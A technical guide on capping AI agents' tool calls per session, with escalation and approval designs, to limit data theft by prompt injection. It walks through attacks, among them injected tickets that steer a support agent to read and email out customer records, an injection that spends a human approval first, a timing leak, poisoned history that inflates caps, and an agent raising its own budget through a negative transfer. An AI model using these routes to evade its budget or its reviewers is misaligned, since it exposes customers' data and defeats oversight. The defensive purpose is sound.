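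The other tools need that half, because an attacker can use all of them in the same session. After 25 lookups, the agent may reveal 25 more records. A search of old tickets returns up to 20, which leaves room for only one search. If honest work needs five, the floor is above the ceiling and no budget fits. The owner then has three options:

- **Lower the yield.** If each search returns at most 5 tickets, five searches return at most 25.
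- **Split the role.** One agent handles ordinary tickets without the search tool. It passes the rest to a second agent, which has more searches and fewer lookups.
- **Require approval for each call.** The budget is zero, and a person permits each search.

Lowering the yield is worth trying first because it doesn't interrupt anyone. The agent may then need more searches to find the same ticket, so the owner should measure the floor again.

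Other kinds of harm need their own ceilings. If colleagues could correct three wrong postal addresses per session, the tool that changes addresses should have a ceiling of three, regardless of the limit on records. Since an attacker may control many sessions, the owner still needs the daily ceilings described earlier.

### How many honest sessions will stop

A cap at the 99.5th percentile stops about 0.5% of legitimate sessions. At a company with 2,000 sessions a day, that is 10 escalations a day (2,000 × 0.005).

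| Cap set at | Honest sessions stopped, out of 2,000 a day | Past sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 20 | 299 |
| 99.5th percentile | 10 | 598 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2 | 2,995 |

These figures are for one tool. If the support agent has three tools, each with a cap at the 99.5th percentile, the caps will stop between 10 and 30 sessions a day, depending on how often the same session exceeds more than one cap. *Beyond IVR* (2026) describes a larger customer-support system that handles more than 6,000 phone calls a day. With one session per call, a single cap at the 99.5th percentile would stop about 30 of them.

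The last column shows how many past sessions the owner needs before using the largest count among them as the cap. If sessions are independent, the chance that all n of them fall below the 99.5th percentile is at most 0.995ⁿ, which drops to 5% at n = 598. With about 600 legitimate sessions, the owner can be 95% confident that the largest count reaches the 99.5th percentile. Collecting that many takes less than a day for a company with 2,000 sessions a day, but a month for a desk that handles 20 tickets a day.

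The largest count may be far above the percentile, because a single unusual session can set it. A larger sample lets the owner ignore the most extreme counts. For example, with 2,000 sessions, the owner can ignore the four largest counts and still be 97% confident that the fifth-largest is at or above the 99.5th percentile.

The sample must also cover the variety of the work. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026. Sessions averaged roughly 23 to 29 tool calls on weekdays and 28 to 34 at the weekend, so a cap based only on weekday sessions could stop too many weekend sessions.

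### When past sessions already contain abuse

The calculation assumes that the past sessions were legitimate, but the owner may not know whether they were. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries, describes an attacker who acts through a trusted procurement agent. In that example, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

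A small amount of abuse can determine the percentile. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 sessions were compromised and made 200 lookups each. They are 1% of the sample, so the 99.5th percentile is 200, even if legitimate sessions never needed more than 15. Setting the four largest aside would not help. The harm ceiling would reveal the problem, because it doesn't depend on past sessions. If the floor is 200 and the ceiling is 50, the owner should read the busiest sessions and check whether the tickets explain the lookups.

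More careful abuse is harder to find. If an attacker added ten lookups to many sessions, the apparent floor might rise from 15 to 25, still below the ceiling, and the owner would unknowingly set a budget that allows the theft. One check is to run the agent on test tickets that colleagues have written, with no text from outsiders, and compare the counts.

A cap that is too low stops legitimate work, and a trial shows the owner how many legitimate sessions it would interrupt before it takes effect. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* advises running new rules on live traffic in a mode that logs each decision without enforcing it. For a budget, the enforcement point would record every session that the cap would have stopped, and a colleague would investigate why each one reached the cap.

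A compromised agent also continues unhindered during such a trial. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports advice to collect at least 30 days of data from the highest-risk agents before tuning detection rules, and notes that those agents keep running in the meantime. Budgets let the owner limit them during that period. The enforcement point can block at the harm ceiling of 50 from the first day, because that ceiling requires no past data, and log sessions that go past 25 without blocking them.

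### Illustrative budgets for four roles

The numbers in this table are examples to illustrate the reasoning for each tool. An owner should replace them with figures from the company's own sessions.

| Role and unit of work | Tool | Budget | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, one ticket | Look up one customer | 25 | Between the floor of 15 and the ceiling of 50 |
| | Search old tickets, 5 results each | 5 | Uses the other 25 records of the tolerable loss |
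| | Email the customer who opened the ticket | 4 | Allows follow-up questions |
| | Export the customer table | 0 | One call exceeds the tolerable loss 800 times over |
| Research, one question | Search the public web | 150 | The results contain no company data |
| | Save a note in the project folder | 20 | A colleague can delete it |
| | Look up a customer | 0 | The work doesn't need it |
| | Send an email | 0 | The user reads the report in the application |
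| Coding, one task | Read a file in the repository | 200 | Most of the work is reading |
| | Run a command in a sandbox without internet access | 100 | Builds and tests fail and need repeating |
| | Open a draft change for review | 1 | A colleague can reject it |
| | Merge or deploy a change | 0 | It affects live systems |
| Finance, a batch of 30 invoices | Read an invoice | 40 | One each, with some to spare |
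| | Draft a payment | 30 | One per invoice, and a colleague can cancel it |
| | Release a payment | 0 | The money may be unrecoverable |
| | Change a supplier's bank details | 0 | One change can redirect every later payment |

The research agent has the largest search budget and no sending tool because it spends its time reading pages that strangers wrote. It is likely to meet an injection sooner or later, so the owner should make sure it has nothing worth stealing and nowhere to send it. Withholding email is not enough, because a search query or the address of a requested web page can also carry data out. The agent therefore has no access to customer records either. If it also had to read private documents, the owner would need to treat every search as a possible send, and 150 searches would be far too many.

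*IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of recorded runs by agents that develop research ideas, suggests that this work needs little besides reading and web retrieval. Reading made up 51.2% of the agents' tool calls and web retrieval 36.5%. Writing and editing accounted for 9.5%, and searching local files for the rest.

Zero is often the right budget because the first call can be the most harmful. Raising the budget for an export tool from zero to one exposes 40,000 records, while raising the lookup budget from 24 to 25 exposes one more. A zero budget also disrupts little work when a role rarely needs the tool. If fewer than one session in 200 uses it, the 99.5th percentile of calls per session is zero, so the work floor is also zero. In the few sessions that do need the tool, the agent can ask a person.

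OpenAI's examples set similar limits. A coding agent asked to fix a bug may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft change, but may not put code into production. In another example, an invoice agent notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount may be permitted, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. A limit on the number or size of payments would not prevent this, so a finance agent needs approval for each payment it releases.

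### The numbers against deployed agents

Data from deployed agents can test these budgets, and the best data is for coding. Liu and colleagues found a median of 13 tool calls per Copilot session, but a tenth of sessions had more than 111. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of 28.5 million tool calls by cloud-based coding agents working on GitHub projects, has a similar mean. *TraceDance* (2026) reports means for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

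Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, measured four of Microsoft's workplace applications. They counted model calls for three of them, and each model call may lead to zero, one or several tool calls. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) counted a question-answering agent's web searches over 24 hours.

| Agent | Unit counted per session | Median | Mean | High percentile |
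|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, Liu and colleagues | Tool calls | 13 | 43.6 | 111.4 (90th) |
| Cloud coding agents, *AgentLogs* | Tool calls | – | 45.6 | – |
| Claude Code, *TraceDance* | Tool calls | – | 52.4 | – |
| OpenClaw, *TraceDance* | Tool calls | – | 22.2 | – |
| Microsoft Coding Agent, Arya and colleagues | Events, mostly tool calls | 14 | – | 963 (99th) |
| Microsoft Deep Research, Arya and colleagues | Model calls | 13 | – | 160 (99th) |
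| Microsoft Enterprise Chat, Arya and colleagues | Model calls | 3 | – | 52 (99th) |
| Microsoft Enterprise Assistant, Arya and colleagues | Model calls | 1 | – | 28 (90th) |
| Question answering, *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* | Web searches | – | 2.6 | – |

The coding budgets in the role table are too small. At Microsoft, 84.2% of the coding agent's events were tool calls, so a session at the 99th percentile makes roughly 810 calls. In Liu and colleagues' data, 35% of calls read a file and 17% ran a command. At those rates, 810 calls would include about 280 file reads and 140 commands, well above the table's budgets of 200 and 100. In *AgentLogs*, 37.4% of calls used the command line, which would mean about 300 commands. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different products, but it suggests that the table's budgets would stop more than 1% of coding sessions.

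If the sandbox has no internet access, an owner could raise both budgets to 400 at little extra risk, because the files can leave only through the draft. The tools that could do the most harm can keep small budgets, since agents use them much less. *TraceLab* (2026) found that three tools accounted for over 80% of Claude's calls and 95% of those by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *AgentLogs*, operations on GitHub itself, such as reading issues and posting comments, made up 3.8% of calls, or fewer than two per session on average.

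A budget of 150 searches per session seems about right for research, or slightly low. The agents in *IdeaTrail* averaged 3.27 tool calls each time the model called any. At that rate, a Deep Research session at the 99th percentile, with 160 model calls, would make about 520 tool calls. About 190 of them (36.5%) would be web searches or page fetches. The question-answering agent needed only 2.6 searches per session, so a budget of 150 would allow far more than it normally uses.

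The evidence for the support agent's budget is weaker. Splunk's *Evaluating AI Agents on Tool Calling and Planning* reports an average of 9.5 tool calls per task for the banking tasks in τ³-bench, a benchmark in which agents work from company documents. The support agent's budget of 34 calls would cover that comfortably, but real customers may ask for several things in one conversation. In Enterprise Chat, the 99th percentile was 17 times the median. If lookups varied as much, a support desk with a median of 4 lookups per ticket would have a 99th percentile near 70. That is above the harm ceiling of 50, so the owner would have to split the role.

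*FORCE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on financial research questions, not payments. Most combinations of model and task had a median of 6 to 12 tool calls per question. These medians do not show how many calls an unusual question needs, so they aren't enough to set a minimum budget.

### Official guidance has few numbers

OpenAI's guide recommends "enforceable limits" on execution and delegation to prevent runaway agents, but doesn't suggest a specific number of calls for any role. It tells owners to judge each deployment by its potential harm, limit the agent's authority to what the task needs, and require an independent check before the agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers.

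AWS also advises giving each agent only the tools its role needs, requiring approval for tools that change data, and setting a rate limit for each agent. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* warns against treating rate limits as only a way to control costs, because an injection that triggers mass tool calls can then run long enough to affect other systems before anyone intervenes. Neither piece of guidance specifies how many calls to allow.

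AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026) shows how to set a separate limit for each combination of tool and user group. An owner could organise per-session budgets the same way, although AWS's limits refill over time. AWS suggests deciding which operations need a person by considering the type of action, the resource it affects, and signals such as request frequency and time of day.

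The six cyber-security agencies recommend never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out any agent that looks up customer records. In their example of a support agent, an attacker compromises a scheduling component that has too much access and uses it to reach the billing and refund agents. The agencies blame broad permissions that nobody rechecks and poor separation between agents. A call budget would limit how much each agent could do but would not correct either fault.

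Published limits can be a poor guide. *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, by kenhuangus, gives limits for a hypothetical agent that investigates suspicious transactions: 100,000 queries an hour, and an alert when a session reads more than 50,000 customer records. An agent that looks for patterns across all customers may need limits that high. But at the company with 40,000 customers, the alert would never sound, and an attacker reading one record per query could copy the table in 24 minutes. AWS's work inspired the matrix, but the limits are one writer's illustration, not AWS guidance.

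### When the work varies too much for one number

One objection to fixed budgets is that agents' work varies too much. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) observes that an agent takes as many steps as it judges necessary, so nobody can reliably predict what a task will cost. AWS concludes that companies need a ceiling that holds however the agent behaves. But a ceiling that suits the longest sessions is loose for the others. The 90th percentile in Copilot sessions is more than eight times the median, and Liu and colleagues argue that uniform policies for computing resources serve such varied users poorly.

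Giving each type of task its own budget reduces how much data an attacker can take. Suppose 90% of support tickets need at most 5 lookups, and the other 10%, from customers with several linked accounts, need up to 25. A single budget of 25 would let an attacker take 25 records in any session. Separate budgets of 5 and 25 lower the average limit to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7 records per session. This works only if the attacker can't choose the ticket type, for example from a menu, so the platform should set the type from something the sender doesn't control, such as whether the account has linked accounts.

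Coding agents could instead have a budget for each user request. The median request to Copilot led to 4 tool calls, and the 90th percentile was 21. Some legitimate requests run long because the agent fails repeatedly. This happened in 9.1% of requests, which typically needed 34 rounds of tool calls.

A per-request budget must renew only when a person writes a new request. In the OpenClaw sessions that *TraceDance* covers, users wrote 30.8% of the inputs that started a new turn. The surrounding software generated the rest, including reminders and scheduled prompts. If these automated inputs also renewed the budget, the agent could keep making tool calls indefinitely with nobody present.

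The owner can also let a planning program estimate the budget for each task, as long as it does this before the agent reads anything from outsiders. OpenAI recommends fixing a task's permitted scope at the start of work. If a user asks a research agent to compare five suppliers, a planner given only this request might allow 40 searches. If a web page later contains an instruction to check 500 more suppliers, the budget stays at 40. The planner may still misjudge the task, so its estimate should be able to lower the role's budget of 150 but not raise it. This method suits research agents better than support agents, because the ticket that defines a support task may contain the injection.

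Budgets also become outdated as the work changes, and the typical session may not reflect the change. According to Anthropic, the median turn in Claude Code has stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. These figures measure duration rather than the number of calls, but a cap set at a high percentile depends on these long sessions.

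A new model can change how many calls a task takes, and so change the budget's floor. On one task in *FORCE-Bench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a median of 12 tool calls and Claude Opus 4.7 made none, although the recording software may have missed some of Opus's calls. An owner should therefore count calls at the enforcement point, which every call passes through, and measure the floor again before switching models.

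AWS recommends reviewing tool permissions every quarter, and OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data or autonomy. Both schedules also suit budget reviews. Once a cap is in force, call counts no longer show how much work legitimate sessions need, because they stop at 25. The owner has to look at how many sessions reach the cap and how many further calls people then approve. If the cap normally stops 10 sessions a day, a day with 20 or more should occur by chance less than once in nine months. Such a day suggests that the work has changed or that someone is attacking the agent.

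The owner should approve any increase. AWS says policies at the most mature companies "adapt from observed behavior", but an attacker can manipulate software that raises budgets to match recent use. Suppose the software sets the budget each month at 20% above the 99.5th percentile of lookups per session. An attacker who controls slightly more than 0.5% of sessions, such as 11 out of 2,000, and uses every permitted lookup would raise a budget of 25 to more than 200 within a year. If the software could not exceed the harm ceiling of 50, the budget would stop there in the fourth month.

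## What happens when a budget runs out

Refusing the support agent's 26th lookup limits how much data can be stolen, but the owner still has to decide what happens to the rest of the session. The agent may be halfway through an unusually complicated ticket, or an attacker may be steering it.

### Refuse, end or pause

| Response at the cap | What it costs | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call and let the agent continue | The work may be incomplete, and a compromised agent keeps its other tools | Public web searches, reading files in a sandbox |
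| End the session | The user gets no result, and someone has to start again | Unattended jobs that are cheap to repeat |
| Pause and escalate | A colleague's time and a wait for the user | Customer lookups, emails, payments |

By default, LangChain refuses the over-budget call with an error message, but the agent can keep using its other tools until the model ends the run. This is fine for a research agent that has used its 150 searches, because it can write the report from what it has found. It is risky for the support agent, which has just read 25 records and may still have four emails it could use to send them out. When the lookup budget runs out, the enforcement point should also suspend every tool that sends or changes anything.

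An agent may respond badly to a refusal even when nobody is attacking it. UiPath's *Custom guardrails* (2026), a guide from an automation software vendor, warns that blocking a tool can make the whole agent fail. Another agent might keep trying. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that blocks risky actions and redirects the coding agent to a different approach. If the agent persists, the software eventually asks the user. According to the newsletter *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, this happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. An owner who lets agents continue after a refusal could set a similar limit on refusals.

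Ending the session is the simplest response. *Concordat* (2026), a design for running agents, stops a run as soon as its allowance of tool calls, text or money reaches zero. The agent may then stop halfway through a set of changes, so *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that manage computer networks, adds the option of rolling the changes back. Rolling back can undo half-finished address corrections, but not lookups or emails.

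An exhausted budget is only one reason to escalate. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should escalate if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. Software outside the model can check the last two conditions. The first gives no protection against an attacker if the compromised agent supplies the estimate.

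### Warnings and what the agent knows

A warning before the cap gives staff time to look at a session before the customer has to wait. If the enforcement point alerts the support desk at lookup 20, honest work at the company with 2,000 sessions a day would set off at most about 10 alerts a day, since the threshold is above the work floor of 15. The cap still has to hold if nobody reads the alerts, because an agent making ten lookups a minute can use the five lookups between the warning and the cap in 30 seconds.

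The owner must also decide whether to tell the agent how many calls remain. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested this on web-search agents with a Budget Tracker, which showed the calls used and remaining for each tool after every tool response. With a budget of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, from 12.6% to 14.6%. With a budget of 10, accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8%. The agent with the tracker and the smaller budget therefore roughly matched the accuracy of the agent without the tracker and with the larger budget, while making 40% fewer searches. These gains are modest, since the main results varied by about a point between runs.

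At the same budget of 10, however, the informed agent made 8.5 searches per question instead of 7.9, and 1.1 page visits instead of 0.6. The display included an instruction to make the best use of available resources. That instruction is reasonable for web searches, but for customer lookups it would encourage the agent to read records it doesn't need.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tested three models on 72 questions that cheap sources could answer, with budgets of 90, 240 and 480 cost units. All three models spent more as the budget grew, without making better choices. Gemini did unnecessary in-depth research on 19.4% of questions under the largest budget, compared with 1.4% under the other two. The smallest budget did not work as a cap, because two of the models spent more than 90 units on average under it.

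A compromised agent that knows its budget can also stop at lookup 25 and never trigger a review. Hiding the budget offers little protection, because the agent can learn it from a single refusal. For the support agent, a sensible compromise is to state the budget, ask the agent to use as few lookups as the ticket needs, and keep the warning threshold private.

### The states of an escalation

An escalation needs a fixed set of states, and the agent must not be able to move itself between them. In *Concordat*, the model may request a human decision, but only an approver supplied by the application can make it.

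```
running       -- cap reached -->             paused
paused        -- reviewer opens the case --> under review
under review  -- reviewer approves -->       granted, then running
under review  -- reviewer declines -->       refused
paused or under review
              -- deadline passes -->         timed out (= refused)
```

When a session is **paused**, the enforcement point suspends all its tools, including those of its sub-agents. It saves the conversation, any drafts and files, the counters, and the exact call it refused. The customer may get a message that the company is still working on the request, but the message should not explain the refusal. In one of Dongol's examples, a private setting determines whether an agent may use an internal tool, and an attacker who can see the refusal learns the setting.

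While a case is under review, only one colleague handles it, so that two people don't make conflicting decisions. The deadline runs from the pause. If it ran from when someone opened the case, a request that nobody opened would never expire.

If the agent is granted a limited number of extra calls, it continues from where it stopped. The enforcement point checks the saved call again before forwarding it.

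If the reviewer refuses to extend the budget, a colleague can take over the ticket and use the agent's drafts. If there are no signs of an attack, the reviewer may instead let the agent finish without further lookups. If there are signs of an attack, nobody should resume the session or copy its history into a new one, because the injected instruction is still in the text.

A request that times out must count as refused, or an attacker could exhaust the budget at night, when no one is there to respond. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* likewise says that in cybersecurity work, an action should not go ahead if its review times out or the reviewer becomes unavailable. AWS recommends an escalation path for unanswered requests, so that legitimate work isn't blocked without anyone noticing. To follow both recommendations, the support desk might pass a request to a second colleague after 30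 minutes and refuse it after two hours.

An approval may arrive just as the deadline passes. The software should record whichever event comes first in one atomic step and ignore the other, as the counter store does with two calls for the same unit.

Saving a session creates its own risks. The support agent's history may contain 25 customer records, so the company should protect it as carefully as the customer table and delete it when the case closes. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its software kit for building agents, advises developers not to put secrets in the stored state unless they intend the secrets to go wherever the state goes. It also suggests storing a version number, because the agent's instructions or tools may change while a request waits.

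### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer needs to see the original task, the calls already made, the records they touched, where the agent sent data, and whether it read untrusted text. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends judging an agent by its trace of calls, including their inputs and outputs, as well as by its final answer.

All the evidence shown to the reviewer should come from the enforcement point's logs. A compromised agent may justify itself by claiming that the customer has forty linked accounts. If the reviewer sees that explanation, the screen should label it as the agent's claim. The screen should also label the ticket text, since an attacker may have written it to persuade both the reviewer and the model.

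Consider two support sessions that both request lookup 26:

| Evidence from the logs | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | Change one delivery address | Merge a business customer's 30 accounts |
| Lookups so far | Customers 1182 to 1206, in order | 25 accounts, all linked to the customer |
| Requested lookup | Customer 1207 | Another linked account |
| Emails sent | One to the ticket's sender, after lookup 5 | None |
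| Untrusted text read | The ticket, before lookup 1 | The ticket, before lookup 1 |

Session A's task needs only one of the 25 records. The consecutive numbers suggest that the agent is working through the customer table, but a business might have opened all 25 accounts on the same day. The reviewer can check the database for links between the accounts and refuses the lookup if there are none.

That doesn't recover the 25 records the agent has already read. The reviewer should open the email, since it may contain the first five records, and treat the other 24 customers' data as exposed until the logs show otherwise.

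The last row of the table is the same for both sessions because a support agent always reads a ticket. The row would be more informative for an agent that normally works only with internal data.

A reviewer who saw only the requested call could not tell the sessions apart, because "look up customer 1207" looks like any other lookup. The sample program in OpenAI's guide asks a person to approve a call based on the tool's name and inputs, so an owner who builds on it has to add the session's history to the approval prompt.

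### What a grant permits

In session B, the reviewer can approve the five remaining lookups. The grant might look like this:

```
tool:        customer lookup
session:     this session only
calls:       5
restricted:  the five linked accounts not yet read
expires:     30 minutes after approval
approver:    a named colleague who did not request the work
```

If the reviewer grants a fixed number of extra calls, G, the session can lose at most (B + G) × y records through that tool, here (25 + 5) × 1 = 30. The support agent's budgets for lookups and ticket searches already allow the full tolerable loss of 50 records. The reviewer can offset the five extra lookups by withdrawing one unused search, which could have returned up to five tickets.

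The expiry prevents unused calls from building up. The approver's name lets the company trace a bad decision. The approver must not be the requester, because someone waiting for a result has a reason to say yes, and an attacker who had taken over the requester's account could approve their own theft.

A grant only raises the number of tool calls allowed. In *Agent libOS*, a budget limits how much permitted work may run but doesn't authorise any of it. Likewise, the five granted lookups must still pass the usual access checks and fit under the daily ceilings.

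The software should also accept only positive whole numbers as grant amounts. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* let an agent increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount of it to another agent, which version 0.0.4 fixed. Clicking "approve" twice should create only one grant.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

The restriction to named accounts protects the grant from an injection. Two of Dongol's examples, analysed with the same proof framework as Budget Race, show why. In both, an agent repeatedly reads an email, waits for Alice to approve a reply, and sends it. The agent also holds private data, but its plan never involves sending it.

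In Tool Approval, Alice's approval permits the next send, whatever it contains. Dongol describes this approval as a budget of one, which an injected instruction can use first. For example, an attacker's email tells the agent to send the private data. If the model follows this instruction after Alice has approved her reply but before the agent sends it, the monitor allows the injected message and then refuses Alice's reply because the approval has been used.

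In Call Approval, the monitor stores the exact reply Alice approved and permits one send with that content. An injected message gets through only if it is identical, so the recipient still receives what Alice approved. Dongol proves that every approved reply eventually goes out and that the agent sends nothing else. The proof covers any injection that asks for a send, provided the model doesn't go on obeying injections forever.

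An attacker who can time the messages can still exploit a small leak. If the private data is the same as Alice's reply, the injected send passes the check and goes out one step before the planned reply would have. If the two differ, the monitor refuses the injected send and the reply leaves at its normal time. The attacker can therefore tell from the timing whether the private data matches the reply.

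With a long reply, a match is extremely unlikely, so the attacker learns almost nothing. The leak matters more if the reply and the private data both come from a short list, such as "yes" and "no". Sending approved messages at set times should hide the difference, though Dongol's proofs don't cover this.

The same distinction applies to the grant in session B. If it allowed any five lookups, an attacker could use them on five other customers through an injection. For an email, the reviewer should approve the recipient and the full text, and the enforcement point should send the stored copy instead of having the model rewrite it.

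Approving exact calls in advance is impractical when each call depends on the last result, as with web searches. In that case, approving a number of calls is enough if the agent has no private data to put in its queries.

### Approval in current products

OpenAI's kit follows the sequence of states closely. When a tool needs approval, the run pauses and returns the pending call with a saved state. The developer's program records the decision and resumes the same run, even if the request came from a sub-agent.

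By default, an approval covers one specific call, which resembles Call Approval. But the developer can extend it to every call to that tool until the run ends. This is looser than Tool Approval because it has no call limit or expiry time, and it survives saving and reloading. The JavaScript edition, OpenAI's *human in the loop*, adds that one approval can cover a batch of actions on a computer screen, such as moving the pointer and clicking. A reviewer therefore needs to see the whole batch.

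OpenAI sets approval rules by tool rather than by number of calls. However, a developer can write the rule as a function, which could check the session's counter and require approval from the 26th lookup onwards.

AWS's callback pattern pauses a workflow at a step the developer has chosen. According to AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions*, the workflow sends out a task token, a random code that identifies the waiting step, and continues when another program returns the token with a success or failure. Without a time limit, the step can wait for up to a year. In AWS's example, the task fails if no answer arrives within 600 seconds. The developer has to ensure that the workflow treats this failure as a refusal.

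Cloudflare's *human in the loop* shows a similar workflow for expense claims, with a seven-day limit and a record of who approved the claim, but neither workflow counts tool calls.

In UiPath, a guardrail applies to one tool and checks its inputs or outputs. A rule can apply to every call or only to some, for example when a payment exceeds a set amount. When all of a guardrail's rules match, the software can log the event, remove fields, block the tool or escalate to a person. None of the available rules counts earlier calls.

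Cursor, a coding tool, paused its agent after a set number of tool calls. A user's post on its forum, *Default stop the agent after 10 tool calls*, quotes a notice that the agent stops after ten calls and that the user can ask it to continue. A later thread, *Get rid of agent limit*, discusses a limit of 25. One user repeatedly told the agent that the limit no longer applied, without success, as one would expect if the count is kept outside the model. Others typed "continue". This pause had few features of a proper grant, because the person who asked for more calls also approved them.

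| Product | What triggers the response | Tied to a count of calls? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent kit | A marked tool, or the developer's own rule | Only if the developer adds one | A person or the developer's program |
| AWS Step Functions | A chosen step in the workflow | No | Whoever returns the token |
| UiPath guardrails | A tool's inputs or outputs | No | A person, if the action is "escalate" |
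| LangChain call limits | Number of calls | Yes | Nobody, the software responds automatically |
| Cursor's early agent | Number of calls | Yes | The user |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Repeated blocked actions | No, it counts refusals | The user |

An owner can combine these parts by setting LangChain to raise an error at the limit and having the surrounding program catch it and start an AWS callback or another approval process. LangChain's limit for a single run counts only calls since the last human message. If the program passes each customer email to the agent as a human message, every new email resets the count, and an attacker can get another 25 lookups by replying to the ticket. The limit on the whole conversation doesn't reset this way.

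## Should a person or an automatic rule grant more calls

A limit that resets with every customer email raises the budget automatically, though nobody intended it to. An owner might also automate increases on purpose, so that a complicated ticket doesn't wait for a colleague. Whether the budget still limits the loss depends on what triggers an increase and whether the increases ever stop.

### What can trigger an increase

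The simplest rule raises the cap whenever the agent reaches it. Suppose the support agent's cap of 25 lookups doubles each time. After eight doublings it is 6,400, more than the 4,800 records that the rate limit alone allows in eight hours. After eleven, it is larger than the whole customer table. If the rule instead adds 25 lookups each time, the cap reaches the size of the table after 1,599 increases. Under either rule, only the rate limit slows the theft.

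Under a more careful rule, the agent explains why it needs more calls and software judges the explanation. But an attacker who is steering the agent can have it give the same explanation an honest agent might give, such as that a customer has 30 linked accounts. Software could check that claim against the customer database, but then the explanation adds nothing, because the owner could have used the same database to set a larger budget when the ticket arrived.

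A third rule raises the cap after good behaviour, for example by one lookup for every day without an incident. After 100 such days, a cap of 25 has grown to 125, and an attacker who sends a first malicious email the next day gets all 125 lookups. The agent earned the increase on honest customers' tickets, which are weak evidence of what it will do when it reads the attacker's. An attacker who already controls some sessions can also avoid causing incidents in them until the cap has risen.

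All three rules fail for the same reason. With G extra calls, the bound of (B + G) × y records holds only if the owner fixes G in advance or someone the attacker can't influence decides each increase.

People also grant unlimited calls when they tell an agent's software to stop asking for approval of a command. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends a fresh approval each time an agent needs to break its isolation rules, because "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, concludes that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but quietly widen what the agent may do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an "always allow"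 rule by June 2026. Most of these rules allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost any other command.

### The case for automatic approval

Human approval is slow, mostly because requests wait for a reviewer. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours in each person's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in the later ones. If a person must grant more calls, a customer with an honest but complicated support ticket late at night may get no help until morning.

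Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and file systems and found that flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do.

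An automated reviewer, usually a second language model that judges the first one's proposed actions, works at any hour and doesn't get tired. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 would have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three actions had to wait for a person.

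Automated reviewers may also be better than people at catching dangerous requests. In an experiment Anthropic ran, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the company's automated reviewer caught 89%. If those figures applied to requests for more lookups, requiring a person to approve them would take longer and catch fewer dangerous ones.

### What people approve

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later figures. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so these rates don't prove carelessness. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it receives. A support desk that receives ten honest escalations a day and one attack a month would approve more than 99% of requests if its reviewers made no mistakes.

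Anthropic's experiment is more informative because it measured how people respond to a request they should refuse. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 910 testers approved it. People caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Even so, the 17% is discouraging because it suggests that people miss most dangerous commands even when they have seen few prompts.

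Users describe themselves as more careful than that. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 63.6% said they look more closely at unexpected requests, which gives some hope that a rare stop gets more attention than a routine prompt.

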